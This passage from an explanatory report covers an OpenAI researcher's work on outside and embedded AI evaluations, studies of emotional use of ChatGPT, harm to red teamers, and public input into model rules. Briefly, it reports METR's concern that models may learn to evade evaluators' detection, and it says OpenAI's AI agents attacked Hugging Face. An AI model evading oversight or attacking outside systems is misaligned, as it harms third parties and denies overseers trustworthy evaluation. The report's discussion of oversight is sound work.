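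Delaying publication can protect the public when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use, but it also gives the company more control over when bad news appears. Assessors have started to set their own conditions. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, follows the standard in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The group gives developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm, but keeps its freedom to publish good-faith research.

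### Assessors inside the company

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also described a limit of outside testing. If later models seemed to behave better, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It said ordinary pre-release evaluations could not settle the question because assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR began to look beyond single models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies also approved which non-public information it could disclose. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes going further by placing independent assessors inside companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public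 reports at least every three months.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The promise followed revelations about how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, another AI research company.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) identified Ahmad as OpenAI's frontier assurances lead and quoted her post on X about the pilot. She wrote that OpenAI was giving access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", and that these mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

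Critics replied that the access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approached Apollo without prior approval, Apollo had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

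Ahmad's statement and the criticism can both be true. Access to sensitive tools may be enough to check a claim that OpenAI has already made, but assessors need to talk freely with staff to find problems nobody has thought to list. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that it will have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. That is a substantial review, but well short of GovAI's continuous assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and its choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

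## Studies of how AI affects people, and public input

Ahmad has also co-written research on how AI systems affect their users and on the working lives of the people who test these systems. Red teamers and outside assessors mostly study what they can get a model to do.

### Testing people and models together

Most safety tests give a model a fixed set of prompts and grade its answers. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* that such tests can overstate or understate harm. Ahmad is the third of the paper's four authors and the only one from OpenAI.

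A benchmark may show that a model produces falsehoods, but they do little harm if users notice and reject them. Other harms build up over a long exchange, as the user and the model influence each other, and a fixed set of prompts cannot reproduce this. Evaluators also cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether a person came to trust it too much or changed their mind because of it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that scored better on ordinary tests did not always do better when people worked with them.

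They propose "human interaction evaluations", in which people use the model and evaluators study the process, the result or both. Designing one takes three stages.

First, evaluators choose a harm and decide which part of the risk to measure. For biological threats, the absolute risk is that a model gives someone critical information. The marginal risk is how much the model adds to what that person could have found with a search engine. The residual risk is what remains after the company restricts access for suspected bad actors.

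Second, they describe the situation by specifying who would suffer the harm, what kind of person is using which model, and how the two interact. A user might give the model orders, ask it for advice or read what it has written.

Third, they choose what to measure. They can judge the finished task, or study the "interaction trace", a record of what the user and the model did along the way. They can also ask users about the experience.

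One of the paper's examples is a test of whether hiring managers rely too much on a language model. Some managers would decide alone, while others would have a model summarise each application, look up information and score the candidate's chances. Evaluators would record the time between queries and ask the managers how much they regretted their decisions. They would need the timing data as well because managers who never noticed the model's mistakes would not regret relying on it.

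Such tests cost more than benchmarks, and they are hard to repeat because companies change their models without notice. Participants recruited online often come from rich Western countries. Exposing participants to hateful or manipulative answers may also be unethical. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using shared protocols, reporting results in a standard way, as medical trials do, and studying existing usage data when an experiment would be unethical. Companies hold most of that data, so the last option depends largely on their cooperation.

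Researchers were still describing the same gap two years later. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring which harmful tasks a person and a model can accomplish together. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that current evaluations focus on task capability and lack a systematic way to assess how a model's behaviour affects its users.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

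In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on "affective use" of ChatGPT, in which people engage with the chatbot emotionally. OpenAI analysed how people were already using ChatGPT, and the MIT researchers ran a randomised trial with OpenAI. Ahmad is one of four primary authors from OpenAI on the main paper and a co-author of the paper about the trial. It is unclear from either paper which parts she worked on.

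For the first part, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 automatic classifiers, each a written instruction asking a language model to look for one sign of emotion, such as loneliness, a request for support or a pet name. They drew partly on data from the red teaming of GPT-4o. They made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with the MIT team, reports nearly 40 million "interactions", which probably refers to the classifications.

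No human read the conversations, which protected users' privacy but kept the researchers from checking doubtful cases. They had tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples, although the results broadly matched what users said about themselves in a survey.

The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of its users with heavy users, meaning anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most showed a given sign of emotion rarely or never. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. In the survey, which drew 4,076 replies, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

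Emotional use was therefore rare, but ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so a habit shared by one in a thousand would involve 400,000 people.

The researchers also followed heavy users over time. Most changed little, but a small number showed more or fewer signs of emotion. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the model or something in the person's life had caused the change.

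The trial was meant to give better evidence about causes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished and received $100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use.

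On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Comparisons between the groups are stronger evidence, though the differences were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, people using either voice were less lonely than people using text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded with longer daily use. Among people who used the chatbot longest, those using the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than those using text.

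People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for people with text, so the type of chatbot affected how long they used it. Adjusting for time means comparing people who used it for equally long, which undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

The trial's most worrying finding was that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so random assignment cannot show which caused which. People with less social contact at the start tended to use it a little more. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

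On the platform, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, but in the trial, where people could not choose between the two, text produced more emotional exchanges than voice. Phang and colleagues infer that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice, which would explain the platform result even if voice does not make people more emotional.

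More than 60% of the people recruited did not finish, and those who did may have differed from those who dropped out. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of their feelings, and warned that 28 days might be too short for meaningful changes. Assigning topics may also have reduced emotional use, which is usually voluntary. Both parts excluded people who said they were under 18. The trial can help a company choose between versions of a chatbot but cannot show whether people would be better off without one.

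A later paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026), reviews a study, also done with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants' preference for support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for support from AI rose by 11.6%. Shi and Fang argue that people often come to rely on AI for comfort by accident, after a conversation about a practical task turns personal.

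This does not contradict the 2025 trial, in which personal conversations were associated with slightly lower emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Someone can come to prefer a chatbot's support without feeling distress when it is unavailable. The study used the same routine as the earlier trial, and Fang worked on both papers, so the result may not be independent evidence. People who state this preference also may not call their friends less often.

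### The people who do the testing

Before the white paper came out, Ahmad had worked with academics and Microsoft researchers on the issue of harm to testers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a one-day workshop at a conference on social computing in Costa Rica that November. Ahmad was one of the workshop's 12 organisers, who included sociologists, an anthropologist and the head of Microsoft's AI red team.

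The organisers wanted to know who does this work and on what terms. Testers may be contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Their identities and employers can affect which faults they find. A permanent employee and a crowd worker may also face different risks when doing the same task. The organisers asked how companies recruit testers, what companies owe them and what power testers have. They noted that nondisclosure agreements often hide the answers. OpenAI uses such agreements, so Ahmad put her name to a criticism that applied to her employer.

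The proposal's discussion of psychological harm drew on research into content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from online platforms and can be harmed by repeated exposure to it. Red teamers face an additional strain because they have to help create the material. Someone testing for racism, for example, must try to make the model write something racist. The organisers asked what safeguards employers could build, but they had no measurements of how often or how badly red teamers were harmed.

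The organisers planned for 20 to 30 participants, who would first try red teaming and then draft either a research agenda or a set of practical tools. That December, three of the organisers developed the argument in an essay with Tarleton Gillespie. The essay, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), called on computer scientists and social scientists to study red-teaming work together before the industry repeated recent mistakes.

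Automating red teaming might spare people the worst material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares it with the drive to automate content moderation and warns that, done badly, it could limit testers' chances to develop their skills.

### Democratic Inputs to AI

Ahmad's early work on public input is the best documented. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced a grant programme, lists her as one of seven authors. The biography OpenAI posted in March 2024 says she led "public input projects" but does not name them.

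OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how the public could decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. Each team had to test a prototype with at least 500 participants, publish a report and release its code. Teams could choose from a list of questions that included when, if ever, an AI assistant should offer emotional support. OpenAI was more interested in better methods than in the answers, and said it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

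Nearly 1,000 applications came in from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams, looking for a range of backgrounds and approaches. It is not documented whether Ahmad took part in the selection.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the grant teams built. The Democratic Fine-Tuning team made a chatbot that presented people with scenarios and produced "value cards" for them to review. Another team, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that opposing political groups could accept. Every guideline from its sessions with Americans, including one on vaccine information, won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each session, a few people felt strongly that an assistant should not be stopped from answering certain questions, and a majority vote overrode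 them.

Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single consultation could soon be out of date. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which made them more likely to approve of how it behaved. The Rappler team had trouble transcribing discussions in the Philippines because speech recognition handled Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

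OpenAI responded by forming a Collective Alignment team, which was to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape the company's models. OpenAI also planned to try out some of the prototypes, but did not report that the grants had changed any model. Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee signed this account, and Ahmad appears only in the acknowledgments.

The work then shifted to the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI defines how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants did not read the Spec. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts selected by OpenAI, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

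The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and that model's earlier training on human preferences may have made its rankings more similar to the participants'.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they had meant.

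The survey fell short of the democratic process that Ahmad and her co-authors had described in 2023, in which a representative group discusses a question and then decides it openly. Participants gave their views separately and OpenAI made the decisions, but the survey did lead the company to change the document that guides its models. Ahmad is not listed among the survey's contributors or in its acknowledgments.
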